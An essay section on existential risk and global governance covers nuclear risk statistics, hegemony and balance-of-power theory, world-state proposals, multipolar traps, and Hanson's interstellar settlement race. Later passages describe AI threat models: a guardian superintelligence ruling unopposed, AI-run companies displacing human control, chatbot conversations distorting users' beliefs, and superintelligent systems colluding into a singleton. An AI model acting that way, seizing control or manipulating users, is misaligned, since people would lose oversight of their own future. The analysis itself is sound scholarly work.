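The risk that a weapon will be used depends heavily on how many possessors it has. Countries with nuclear weapons have accumulated roughly 500 country-years since Nagasaki without an attack. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on the risk from a single possessor at 0.6 percent a year. If a future weapon had 100 possessors, each as careful as today's nuclear states, the record would be compatible with a 45 percent chance of use every year. Laplace's rule would give 18 percent. It would take about 300,000 country-years without an attack to be confident that 100 possessors together ran a risk below 0.1 percent a year.

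That calculation treats the possessors as independent. If war arises between pairs of rivals, the danger grows faster, since nine possessors form 36 pairs and 100 form 4,950. But most pairs have no quarrel, and many of 100 nuclear-armed states might stay out of conflicts that the superpowers once felt obliged to join.

The nuclear record is a poor guide to the danger from individuals and small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which preached that the world was about to end, had money, scientists and an interest in nuclear weapons. It even looked for uranium on a sheep station in Australia, but it never came close to building a bomb. It did make the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Fear of retaliation did not stop its members. They failed to cause a far larger disaster because the necessary weapons were hard to make. That difficulty is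 also the main reason no small group has caused a nuclear disaster, and a technology that made such weapons easy to build would remove that protection.

Biological weapons are easier to hide than nuclear weapons, which makes a ban on them harder to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Western governments learned the program's full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Missile silos are visible to satellites, but a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and it is even harder to tell what the computers in a data center are doing.

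Nuclear weapons were in one respect harder to manage than an engineered disease would be, because no country has ever had a reliable defense against a large nuclear attack. The superpowers had to depend on each other's restraint. Countries could also protect themselves against an engineered disease, but the nuclear age provides no comparable experience for judging how much that would help.

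## What theories of hegemony and balance of power predict

The nuclear age has lasted 81 years, and two powers dominated most of it. International relations scholars draw on a much longer history to explain how the distribution of power among states affects war. They disagree about whether the world is safer with one leading state or several evenly matched ones. A *hegemon* is a state strong enough to lead the others and set most of the rules. It has less power than Bostrom's singleton, because other states can still defy it and may eventually replace it.

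### Why one leader might keep the peace

Hegemonic stability theory, the idea that order needs a leader, began in economics. Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country stabilized the world economy. A stabilizer would have kept buying foreign goods, lent money when private investors had stopped, and supplied cash to banks during a panic. Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States was unwilling.

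The leader's size matters because stability benefits every country, including those that pay nothing towards it. Suppose stability costs 10 units and is worth 100 to the whole world. A country that receives 5 percent of the benefit would pay 10 to gain 5, so it leaves others to pay, while a country that receives 20 percent gains 20 and will pay the whole cost. But two or three large countries could also share the cost. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions can outlast the hegemon that built them, because they are easier to maintain than to create.

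The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied the idea of hegemony to war. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) traces his theory to Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In this theory, a stable system has a clear hierarchy and a leader that no state challenges. Because some economies grow faster than others, a lesser state begins to catch up with the leader. The two rivals gather allies until the system splits into hostile blocs, and a minor crisis then sets off a war. The winner organizes a new order, which lasts until power shifts again. In the Greek case, Athens grew through trade and sea power while Sparta fell behind, and the alarmed Spartans issued the ultimatum that brought on the war.

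A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, set out in *World Politics* (1958), also predicts peace when one state is far ahead, because a much weaker challenger would lose a war and a secure leader does not need one. The risk of war rises when a challenger that resents the existing order grows about as strong as the leader. A contented challenger can pass the leader peacefully, as the United States passed Britain around 1900.

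### Why a balance might keep it

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have to protect themselves because no authority stands above them. A state much stronger than its neighbors frightens them whatever its intentions, and they respond by arming or forming alliances against it. These reactions produce a balance of power even if every government would rather dominate.

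Waltz thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several. When there are several, each depends on allies. An ally can drag it into a war, as Austria-Hungary did to Germany in 1914, or leave the fighting to others, as Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped to do with Hitler. When there are only two, each relies mostly on its own weapons and has one serious opponent to watch.

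Two evenly matched powers are less likely to go to war in Waltz's theory and more likely to in Organski's. If states reliably combine against the strongest, as Waltz's theory predicts, they will combine against any project that is close to creating a guardian. If they often fail to, a guardian will be easier to establish than his theory suggests.

### How well the theories fit the record

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of the strongest states over periods of about twenty years, starting in 1860, and used national income to measure power. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one state was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten. If overtaking made no difference, all five wars would fall into the first group less than 2 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because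 the two world wars account for most of the five cases, so the cases are not independent.

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counted 16 cases from the past five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Critics dispute his choice of cases. Both cases that began after 1945 stayed peaceful, which may reflect nuclear deterrence.

In a broader statistical test in 1972, J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey measured how unevenly the major powers shared population, industry and military strength between 1820 and 1965, and compared this with the amount of war that followed. Greater concentration of power went with less war in the twentieth century, as Organski would expect, but with more war in the nineteenth. No simple rule about concentration fits both centuries, so other factors must matter, such as the leading state's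 aims.

A dominant power can itself be the aggressor. *The Past and Future of War* identifies rising powers and dominant powers seeking hegemony as the most aggressive states. Its examples include Philip II's Spain, Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany. By its count, great powers were at war 95 percent of the time from 1500 to 1700, long before any weapon could end civilization.

The historical record also weighs against the claim that balancing prevents domination. *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects studies of state systems outside modern Europe, including those of ancient Persia, Rome, India and China. A companion article by the editors and their colleagues, covering eight such systems over two thousand years, reported that lasting hegemonies formed routinely. In China, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC, after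 repeatedly breaking up their alliances against it.

Balancing often fails because each threatened state would rather leave the resisting to others. Where no hegemony formed, *The Balance of Power in World History* gives less credit to balancing than to conquerors' inability to administer the lands they took and to new states joining at the edges of the system. Neither obstacle would do much to stop a superintelligence, because it could administer the whole planet and no states remain outside the system to join it.

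The evidence is mixed even in European history, on which scholars built balance-of-power theory. *Balancing, Stability, and War*, an article about the Napoleonic period, argues that states did not balance against France until 1813–1815, although the threat was as great as the later one from the Soviet Union. This reading is disputed, since Britain organized one coalition after another, but Austria and Prussia did send troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812.

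The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and summarized his conclusions in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009). He thinks the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version might be consistent with the evidence, but it does not predict that a balance of power will result.

Whether states resist also depends on what they fear from the leader. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared alliances in Europe with those in the global maritime system over five centuries. In Europe, states often formed coalitions against the strongest land power. At sea, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller as power grew more concentrated, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access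 to markets than about gaining other great powers' territory. If that is right, a project to build a guardian would provoke less resistance if others had reason to believe it would leave them most of what they have.

### The years of American dominance

The collapse of the Soviet Union made the international system unipolar, with the United States as its only great power. Waltz expected other powers to rise and restore a balance fairly soon. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity would be durable and peaceful because the American lead was so large that no state could hope to win a contest for leadership, and weaker states had reason to side with the United States. He thought the main threat to this peace was that the United States might withdraw from the world.

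Wohlforth later argued in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* that states can also fight over status, because people care about rank for its own sake. When the hierarchy is clear, states have less reason to fight over their place in it, so a return to several near-equal powers could revive conflicts that material interests alone would not explain. He conceded that the effect of status is hard to separate from that of other motives.

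In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro accepted that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one, but identified other ways war could start. In a world with two or more great powers, a small state threatened by one of them can ask another for protection. With only one great power, it has nobody to ask, so it may try to build nuclear weapons, and the dominant state may attack to prevent that. A small state may also misjudge what the dominant state will tolerate, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. If the dominant state withdraws instead, medium-sized powers may fight each other.

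Monteiro counted wars since 1816. His unit was the "great power year", so a year with six great powers counts as six great power years. The last column of the table shows how many of these wars began per calendar year, calculated from his totals.

| System | Share of great power years at war | Wars involving a great power | Wars per 100 great power years | Wars per 100 calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
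| Multipolar, 1816–1945 | 18% | 33 | 4.2 | 25 |
| Bipolar, 1946–1989 | 16% | 3 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Unipolar, 1990–2011 | 59% | 4 | 18.2 | 18 |

On Monteiro's measure, which describes the typical great power, unipolarity is more than four times as prone to war as multipolarity or bipolarity. For the world as a whole, counted per calendar year, unipolarity is less warlike than multipolarity but more warlike than bipolarity. Its ranking against multipolarity changes because an average multipolar year had about six great powers. The unipolar figures rest on only four wars in 22 years, so one war more or less would change them noticeably.

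Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of describing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He argued that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern state system began, whether measured by wars, deaths or a person's chance of dying in organized violence. But he conceded that his own theory had not explained peace among the second-rank powers without assuming that the United States would choose to provide security, and that it had said little about wars involving small states.

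The two largely measured different things. For existential risk, wars between powers that can devastate the world matter far more than wars against states that cannot strike back. Unipolarity removed the most obvious pair of rivals with that capacity, but the United States still faced states that could deter it. Monteiro counts Russia, China and six other nuclear states as "major powers" of this kind, and their arsenals kept American dominance well short of world rule.

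Unipolarity may also be ending. *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (Toft 2025) describes an American decline and a rising bipolar system with China. Organski's theory gives reason to fear this change, while Waltz's gives some reason to welcome a bipolar world if we get through the transition. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro thought American military preponderance could last in a nuclear world if Washington accommodated the economic growth of competitors such as China, but he expected it to bring frequent wars.

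Permanence is attractive because each past hegemon only delayed the next hegemonic war. Some geographers whom Gilpin cites saw a war of this kind about once a century. If that pattern continued, and one such war in twenty destroyed humanity or its potential, these wars alone would give a divided world a hazard rate of about 5 percent a century. Both numbers are very uncertain, and there has been no great-power war on that scale since 1945.

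### From hegemony to a world authority

Nuclear weapons led some theorists to ask whether the cycle could end for good. James Burnham argued in 1947 that these weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Daniel Deudney agrees with Burnham and other "nuclear one-worlders" that states can no longer protect their people by ordinary means, because even a small state may be able to destroy a large one. But he thinks a world state would create a new danger because it would control all the means of violence.

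Deudney's alternative, developed in articles from 1995 and 2019, is to restrain the weapons without merging the states. Governments would dismantle many of their weapons, separate the parts of others and make the rest slower to use. Any launch would need the agreement of several independent authorities. Even the strongest states would depend on the resulting institution for their security, but no single body could use the weapons to rule. Buterin's proposal that three international bodies must all sign before industrial AI chips can run follows a similar principle.

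Deudney's plan suits weapons that inspectors can count and governments can lock away. If a state seized its warheads back, reassembling the arsenal would take long enough for others to respond. Nobody could lock away a published recipe for a pathogen, and a copied AI model could start running in minutes. The plan would therefore reduce the risk of war between states more than the risk from a cheap weapon in private hands.

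In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt predicts a full world state, which he defines as an institution with a worldwide monopoly on legitimate organized violence. He guesses that it will emerge within about 200 years, partly because of weapons but mainly because people want recognition, meaning acceptance as equals with rights and a distinct identity. People will sometimes give up their safety for this. Those who lack recognition fight for it, and those who dominate them find that respect from supposed inferiors means little, so one-sided domination is unstable.

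In Wendt's account, states first accept each other's right to exist, which limits what they fight over, and then band together against the few that still attack their neighbors. As long as a strong state can leave the arrangement, no state can be sure that others will keep recognizing it. Only a world state can prevent anyone from leaving, so Wendt thinks every other arrangement will eventually break down, though progress toward a world state may be reversed for long periods.

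Wendt's argument requires that the oppressed can make domination hard to sustain. They could do so in human empires, which relied on people as soldiers and officials. If machines could easily suppress every revolt, an unequal world might be perfectly stable, with nothing pushing it towards equality. A guardian would also not need its subjects' respect. It could keep humans safe as its wards without ever treating them as equals, and their struggle for recognition would continue with no prospect of success.

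### Jebari and Adler's forecast

Jebari and Adler (2025) apply these theories to human extinction in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies. They argue that humanity will probably unite under a "world system of governance", which would sharply reduce the risk of extinction for a long time. They see this as a reason to believe that the present danger is temporary. Such a system could be a centralized state or a union so closely connected that war between its members became practically impossible. It would reduce armed conflict, settle disputes with an authority people regard as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier.

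They describe three ways in which it would lower risk:

- War between great powers would be less likely. Jebari and Adler think only such wars could use enough weapons to threaten extinction.
- Governments would feel less pressure to develop dangerous technology in a hurry. The Soviet biological weapons program, which accidentally released anthrax in 1979, is one of their examples.
- Countries could cooperate on shared dangers, such as pandemics, and trust one another with risky projects, such as a system for deflecting asteroids.

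The theories of Wendt, Deudney and liberal scholars all predict some version of this outcome. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until member states have no reason to fight, much as in the European Union. Jebari and Adler take no position on which theory is right.

This agnosticism makes their forecast look better supported than it is. The theories are rivals, and each explains the outcome by a process that some of the others reject. Wendt thinks any system that states can leave is unstable, yet liberals expect history to end in a voluntary union. Waltz's followers expect neither kind of unity. Several theorists have predicted some form of unity, but this falls far short of showing that unity is probable.

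Jebari and Adler consider four objections, including Thorstad's argument that a united world would value survival at most about twenty times as much as a divided one. They answer that unity would reduce risk mainly by changing what states can do to each other.

Jebari and Adler mostly cite theorists who believe the system would last. Francis Fukuyama thought liberal democracy had won the contest of ideologies, and Deudney thinks mutual restraint would be stable at least while Earth is the only geopolitical actor. But these are predictions about institutions that do not yet exist. Jebari and Adler's own conclusion is more cautious. They claim to have strengthened the case that humanity will survive the centuries, and perhaps the millennia, after the time of perils, but not necessarily the case that it will last a billion years.

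They reply to the objection that unity might come too late by pointing out that institutions have multiplied and that trade grew from about 25 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 63 percent in 2022. But trade had already reached about 61 percent in 2008, so nearly all of that growth came in the first 36 years. Trade also grew rapidly before 1914 and did not prevent the First World War. The collapse of nuclear arms control in 2026 is another reason to doubt that institutions only grow stronger.

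John Mearsheimer raises the last objection, arguing that oceans prevent any state from conquering distant rivals and that strong states use institutions for their own ends. Jebari and Adler reply that drones, satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear-powered fleets have made distance less of a barrier. They leave liberal scholars to answer the point about institutions, although it is more damaging to a system that is supposed to grow peacefully.

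They do not estimate how much risk unity would remove. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord guesses that about a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if great powers were certain not to fight. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points. If a guardian prevented only that tenth, and creating it added a 10 percent risk, it would need more than five centuries to offset the added risk, even if it never failed. The case for any world authority is stronger if it can also control cheap weapons and reckless AI development, which Jebari and Adler's voluntary unions might not be able to do.

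The comparison also depends on when a world state emerges. If a safe one emerged after Wendt's 200 years, the risk of waiting for it would be about 2 percent in a divided world with a 1 percent risk per century, and about 36 percent in one with a 20 percent risk. If creating a guardian added a 10 percent risk, waiting would be safer in the first case but more dangerous in the second.

Jebari and Adler's opening definition of existential risk includes permanent enslavement, but they then count only extinction, so a world tyranny that kept everyone alive forever would count as a success. They require that people regard the authority as legitimate, but this offers little protection, since a government that controlled all information might persuade its subjects of almost anything. The paper therefore shows how unity could help humanity survive but leaves open whether unity would lower total existential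 risk.

### Where a guardian differs from a hegemon

Monteiro limits his theory to systems in which other states keep substantial freedom of action. If the dominant power could control the external behavior of every other state, he says, the system would be hierarchical and the theory would no longer apply. A guardian would have that power. The United States could not overrule Russia or China even at its strongest, so the unipolar years are evidence about one kind of divided world, and little evidence about a singleton.

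Past hegemons always had rivals or potential rivals. Competitors copied their technology, and the hegemons' economies slowed while the cost of their commitments grew. They also depended on human populations for soldiers, taxes and obedience. Wohlforth points out that costly wars in Korea and Vietnam led Washington to turn to proxy forces and covert operations. A guardian that controlled the most advanced technology and ran its own machines would have no such rivals, would not inevitably decline and would not need human cooperation.

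Several lessons from past hegemonies therefore do not carry over to a guardian. The rise and fall of empires gives no reason to expect a guardian to fall on a similar schedule, so it cannot be used to estimate the guardian's hazard rate, *g*. Monteiro's finding that dominant states keep fighting small ones probably does not apply either, because those wars depended on small states' hopes of escaping or deterring the leader. But the limits that made hegemons unreliable protectors also made it possible to defeat bad ones. A coalition defeated Nazi Germany a little over twelve years after Hitler came to power, whereas nobody could defeat a guardian that had turned bad.

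The danger of war during power transitions does carry over, because until a guardian exists, the governments that fear it are ordinary ones with ordinary weapons, and one of them might well decide to fight while it still could. A state that loses its rank in a normal transition may recover it, and Germany was able to fight again 21 years after its defeat in 1918. A state that lost its independence to a permanent guardian would never get another chance, so it would have more to gain from a war to stop the project, even one it would probably lose.

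The history of restraint by hegemons applies only partly to a guardian superintelligence. After 1945 the United States bound itself to allies through institutions that gave them a voice, and the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that this made its leadership widely acceptable. A project to build a guardian could likewise give other countries a share in the design and set credible limits on what the guardian may do. But the United States also had reason to keep its promises, because it needed its allies' bases, markets and support. An established guardian would not depend on anyone in this way, so its makers would have to build in the restraint.

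## Competition that erodes values and the race for space resources

A divided world could avoid every great war and still lose most of what people care about. If giving up something valuable brings an advantage, others must give it up too or fall behind. The gradual loss that results is called *value erosion*. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits the term to the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Value erosion requires no attack or accident, so hazard rates estimated from wars and weapons don't include it.

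### The multipolar trap

A *multipolar trap* is a situation in which competition forces each party to give up something all of them value. Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularized the idea. In one of its examples, a thousand identical fish farms share a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's pollution costs $300 a month. If *k* farms pollute, a polluting farm earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

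| Farms that pollute | A polluting farm earns | A farm with a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 500 | $500 | $200 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to the extra pollution, so switching it off pays whatever the others do. When every owner does this, they all earn nothing, although they could each have earned $700 a month by keeping their filters on. The first owner to reinstall a filter would lose another $299 a month. Once more than 700 farms pollute, the ones with filters lose money and eventually close, so only polluters remain, even if a quarter of the original owners would never have chosen to pollute.

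*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and suggests that making them 95 percent selfish would change the result. It would not change the result on this lake, where one farm's pollution costs the other farms $999 in total and leaves its owner $299 better off. An owner who gave his neighbors' losses 5 percent of the weight of his own would compare about $50 with $299 and still pollute. He would have to give them about 30 percent to stop. A weight of 5 percent is enough only where the harm to others is at least about twenty times the gain.

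Agreement can work better than kindness. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licenses, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. Assadi uses this case, which comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, to show that people can solve such problems without a state. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, and it probably helped that a cheat had to take someone else's spot in plain view of that person. AI developers in rival countries cannot watch each other as easily.

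Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* starts from Alexander's fourteen examples of such traps, but the world still contains plenty that pure competition would have removed. Alexander gave four reasons for this: spare resources, physical limits on how far anyone can be exploited, competitors often having to please people, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three. He hoped for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to end the competition and cultivate human values. Such an entity would be a guardian with a very broad mandate.

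### When competition selects the competitors

Fish farmers who pollute their shared water to stay competitive still want it clean. Over a longer period, though, competition could change who exists and what they want. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways this could happen among digital minds. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules that do it better, until a rich and complex economy contains nobody who is conscious. In the other, minds lose their taste for music, humor, play and friendship. Bostrom suggests that these pursuits may have evolved partly as signals of health and ability that are hard to fake. If an easy test could measure ability directly, they would use resources without giving any competitive advantage, and minds that did nothing but work would outgrow the rest. Bostrom later thought a singleton might be the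 only remedy for some coordination problems, including this one.

The speed of this change depends on growth rates. Suppose people who keep such pursuits increase their wealth by 1.8 percent a year, single-minded workers increase theirs by 2 percent, and the workers start with 1 percent of the world's wealth. The workers would need about 23 centuries to own half of it. If AI made both groups' wealth grow ten times faster, the workers would need less than three centuries.

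The slower group is still getting richer, however. Its share of the total shrinks, but it can keep its music unless the faster group seizes what it owns or bids up the price of something it needs. How much competition destroys therefore depends heavily on whether slower groups can keep what they have.

Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers usually won fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they displaced. Assadi uses this case to illustrate an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A future that resulted from a compromise among the powers would not count as evolutionary, even if it satisfied none of them completely.

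Modern life seems to contradict this picture. Many countries have survived despite restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which are more dangerous and make people ill. Constitutions and religions have kept old decisions in force for centuries. Assadi thinks the present may be unusual because people are far richer than subsistence requires, which leaves room for choices that don't pay. Technology also changes so fast that no way of life has time to take over before the conditions that favored it disappear. But population could catch up with wealth if growth reaches physical limits, and the most competitive ways of life would have time to take over if invention slows. Value erosion might therefore be worst in a mature civilization, when Bostrom expects the danger from new inventions to decline.

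### Institutions that stop needing people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a nearer-term version of the problem. In its main story, AI systems take over the management of companies. The companies that automate fastest win, trade increasingly with one another, and become too complex for any person to follow. They keep expanding production until they have used up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. No AI in the story plots to seize power. Making one company's AI safer would change little, because if that company stopped, others would take over its business.

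The owners of the fish farms know exactly what is happening to the lake, but that doesn't save them. So AI systems that faithfully served their owners would help less by warning them where this was heading, as one reply suggests, than by making it easier to reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. The disagreement is about whether AI will make agreement easier more quickly than it makes competition harsher.

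*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden takeover. People influence institutions by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to make it. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unpaid taxes and an army that refuses to fire. As AI takes over the work, voting, buying and the threat to stop cooperating all lose their force. Losses in one area also speed up losses in another, since companies that earn their money through AI can lobby for laws that let them replace more people.

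People could lose the power to resist in either world, which weakens the case for both. They could not resist a bad guardian by withholding their work, because it would not need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they could become equally powerless among many competing companies and states, but so slowly that no single moment would prompt them to resist.

Early data doesn't settle the argument. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours through 2024 and could rule out effects larger than 1 percent. But the argument concerns AI that can replace most human work, which the chatbots of 2024 could not do.

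*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, measured something closer to individual dependence. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the problem became more common over time. Users also rated the riskier conversations more highly, which could create a small multipolar trap if companies compete for high ratings. The study did not measure whether governments or economies are slipping out of human control.

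### Hanson's race for the stars

Competitors on Earth eventually run out of room, but space would let the race continue for billions of years. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modeled the settlers such a race would produce. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, but the model applies equally well to humanity's descendants.

In the model, space is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which spends its resources on launching more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because nobody can easily enforce a claim to an empty star against settlers traveling at a good fraction of the speed of light. Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how far its seeds will fly, how fast they will travel and how well they are protected against dust and radiation. The number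 of seeds that reach their destination is

G = R / (C × A)

where *R* is what the colony has saved up, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose a colony has the resources to launch 1,000 seeds. If it sends them on an easy journey that one in ten survives, it will have 100 daughter colonies. If it sends them much farther and faster, so that only one in 1,000 survives, it will have one. The fast colony's descendants never grow in number, but they always reach the next star first. As long as frontier colonies have more than one surviving daughter on average, some of their descendants can get ahead of the others by giving up the extra daughters for speed. This stops only when frontier colonies have exactly one surviving daughter on average.

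Settlers at the frontier therefore put almost all their resources into speed and survival. If the danger per light-year is constant, a seed that can travel twice as far on average before being destroyed turns a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival into one in a million. Hanson calculates that settlers would use up to a million times as many resources to get such a seed. After enough generations, the settlers' original wishes hardly matter, because the only families left at the frontier are those that did whatever kept them there. Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilization.

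Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers would use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore anything that takes too long to pay off, such as collecting most of a star's light. Much of the universe's physical wealth would therefore survive, and the loss would be largely the civilizations that might have used it. Slower settlers could come later and live on what was left, though Hanson says he has not considered this possibility carefully. They would also arrive late almost everywhere, and a wave moving at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed would reach less than half of the volume.

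Hanson's conclusions follow mathematically from his assumptions, but there is no evidence about real interstellar settlers to test those assumptions against. He assumes that settlers' values vary or mutate, that colonies act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to have a substantial effect. *Space races* challenges the last assumption. Settlers in Hanson's model make short hops and so go through many generations, whereas settlers who launched straight at distant targets would go through only a few. Natural selection cannot do much in two or three generations, so these settlers would keep roughly the values they started with, whether good or bad.

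### Why distance limits a guardian

A guardian could not police this race from Earth. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, over four years to reach the nearest star, and tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy. If somebody near the closest star began building a dangerous weapon, the guardian would learn of it over four years later, and its response would take at least four more years to arrive.

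The guardian would therefore have to travel with the settlers, as a copy on every ship. Those copies would have to keep agreeing for millions of years while barely able to consult one another. Assadi gives some reasons AI might manage this better than any human institution. Digital systems can correct copying errors, they don't die and leave successors who disagree with them, and engineers could restore an earlier version of one that had drifted. But a copy that learns from its surroundings will still change, and nobody knows how much two copies can learn separately before they stop behaving like one agency.

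A guardian would also have to exist before the first settlers leave at close to the highest possible speed, because no later ship could overtake them and they would remain permanently outside its reach. In Hanson (2008), *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". The end of that era might be the best available estimate of the deadline for creating a permanent guardian. It is probably far beyond the next few centuries, although very fast progress in AI could bring it closer.

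The philosopher Émile Torres, in an article for Nautilus, draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could raise the probability of human annihilation. Torres reasons that settlers would evolve apart, and that distances would be too great for one ruler to govern them all or for threats of retaliation to work reliably. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply, calls this picture "largely flawed" and warns that taking it seriously could delay settlement. Distance would slow an attacker as much as a policeman, and each colony would have a whole star's energy for its defense. But a weapon traveling close to the speed of light would arrive soon after defenders first saw its launch. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

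Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. After that, no single guardian could protect every group, but rivals in one group could not attack another either.

### Keeping values while competing

If defense were much easier than attack, people could ignore their competitors and live as they liked. Assadi calls this condition a strong defensive advantage and cites the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean as a possible precedent. Before ships could reach them, distance protected their way of life from farming societies that would have defeated them on a continent.

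People who expect to be safe eventually could also compete as hard as anyone until then and turn to what they care about afterward. Assadi credits the first version of this argument to Carl Shulman. A probe that settles other galaxies already has to carry a vast amount of technical knowledge, and an instruction to build happy societies at the end would add almost nothing. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind its rivals after 10 billion light-years, which is trivial compared with the ordinary accidents of the journey. Over an infinite distance even that slowdown would lose the race, but the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach.

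This is a strong answer to Hanson, because settlers would gain almost no speed by abandoning their values. If patient settlers and single-minded ones started on equal terms, each group might end up with about half of the reachable universe. A future half as good as possible would be a great loss, but few people would call it a drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The argument is weaker for values that cannot be postponed. A company that gives its staff time for their families bears the cost now and does not recover it later in the race. Much of what people value is how they live from day to day, so billions of years of settlers postponing all of it would be a poor outcome even if the last generation lived well. Patient settlers would also burn resources during the race, although they could stop once few unclaimed stars were left. Assadi doubts that people will be willing to give up consumption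 today for such distant benefits.

### Agreements without an enforcer

Rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both, and the usual explanation is that they cannot trust each other's information or promises. Suppose two countries agree that one would win a war with 60 percent probability, and consider dividing the disputed territory 60 to 40. As Assadi points out, the deal would make the stronger country even stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Technology might help. Governments could hand over large deposits that they would forfeit by breaking a treaty. Cryptography may one day let a country prove that its missiles could survive an attack without revealing where they are.

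AI systems might be able to go further by reading each other's code. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Critch and colleagues on programs that cooperate once they have checked how the other program will respond. On the lake, each owner could hand control of his filter to a program that runs it only if every other farm's program is bound by the same rule. If one owner withdrew, all the filters would switch off and he would earn nothing, instead of earning $999 while the others paid for clean water. Keeping the filter on would then be in everyone's interest. This works only if every farm takes part and the program each owner shows the others is the one that controls his filter.

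Both conditions are hard to meet. Assadi notes that if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, reading their code may reveal little about how they will behave. Experts can miss deception even in ordinary code. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software for verifying nuclear disarmament that looked harmless but contained a hidden way to cheat. The winning program changed how much data it analyzed, so that an object containing very little fissile material passed as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Rivals might build an AI together to enforce treaties, and it would have to withstand the same kind of trick.

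The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others expect superintelligent systems to cooperate so well that they behave like a single agent. Assadi thinks it is far too early to be confident of this. If the systems did cooperate this well, there would be no danger of value erosion, but the world would no longer be multipolar. The systems would jointly form a singleton whose goals came from their bargaining, and people might have had little say in those goals.

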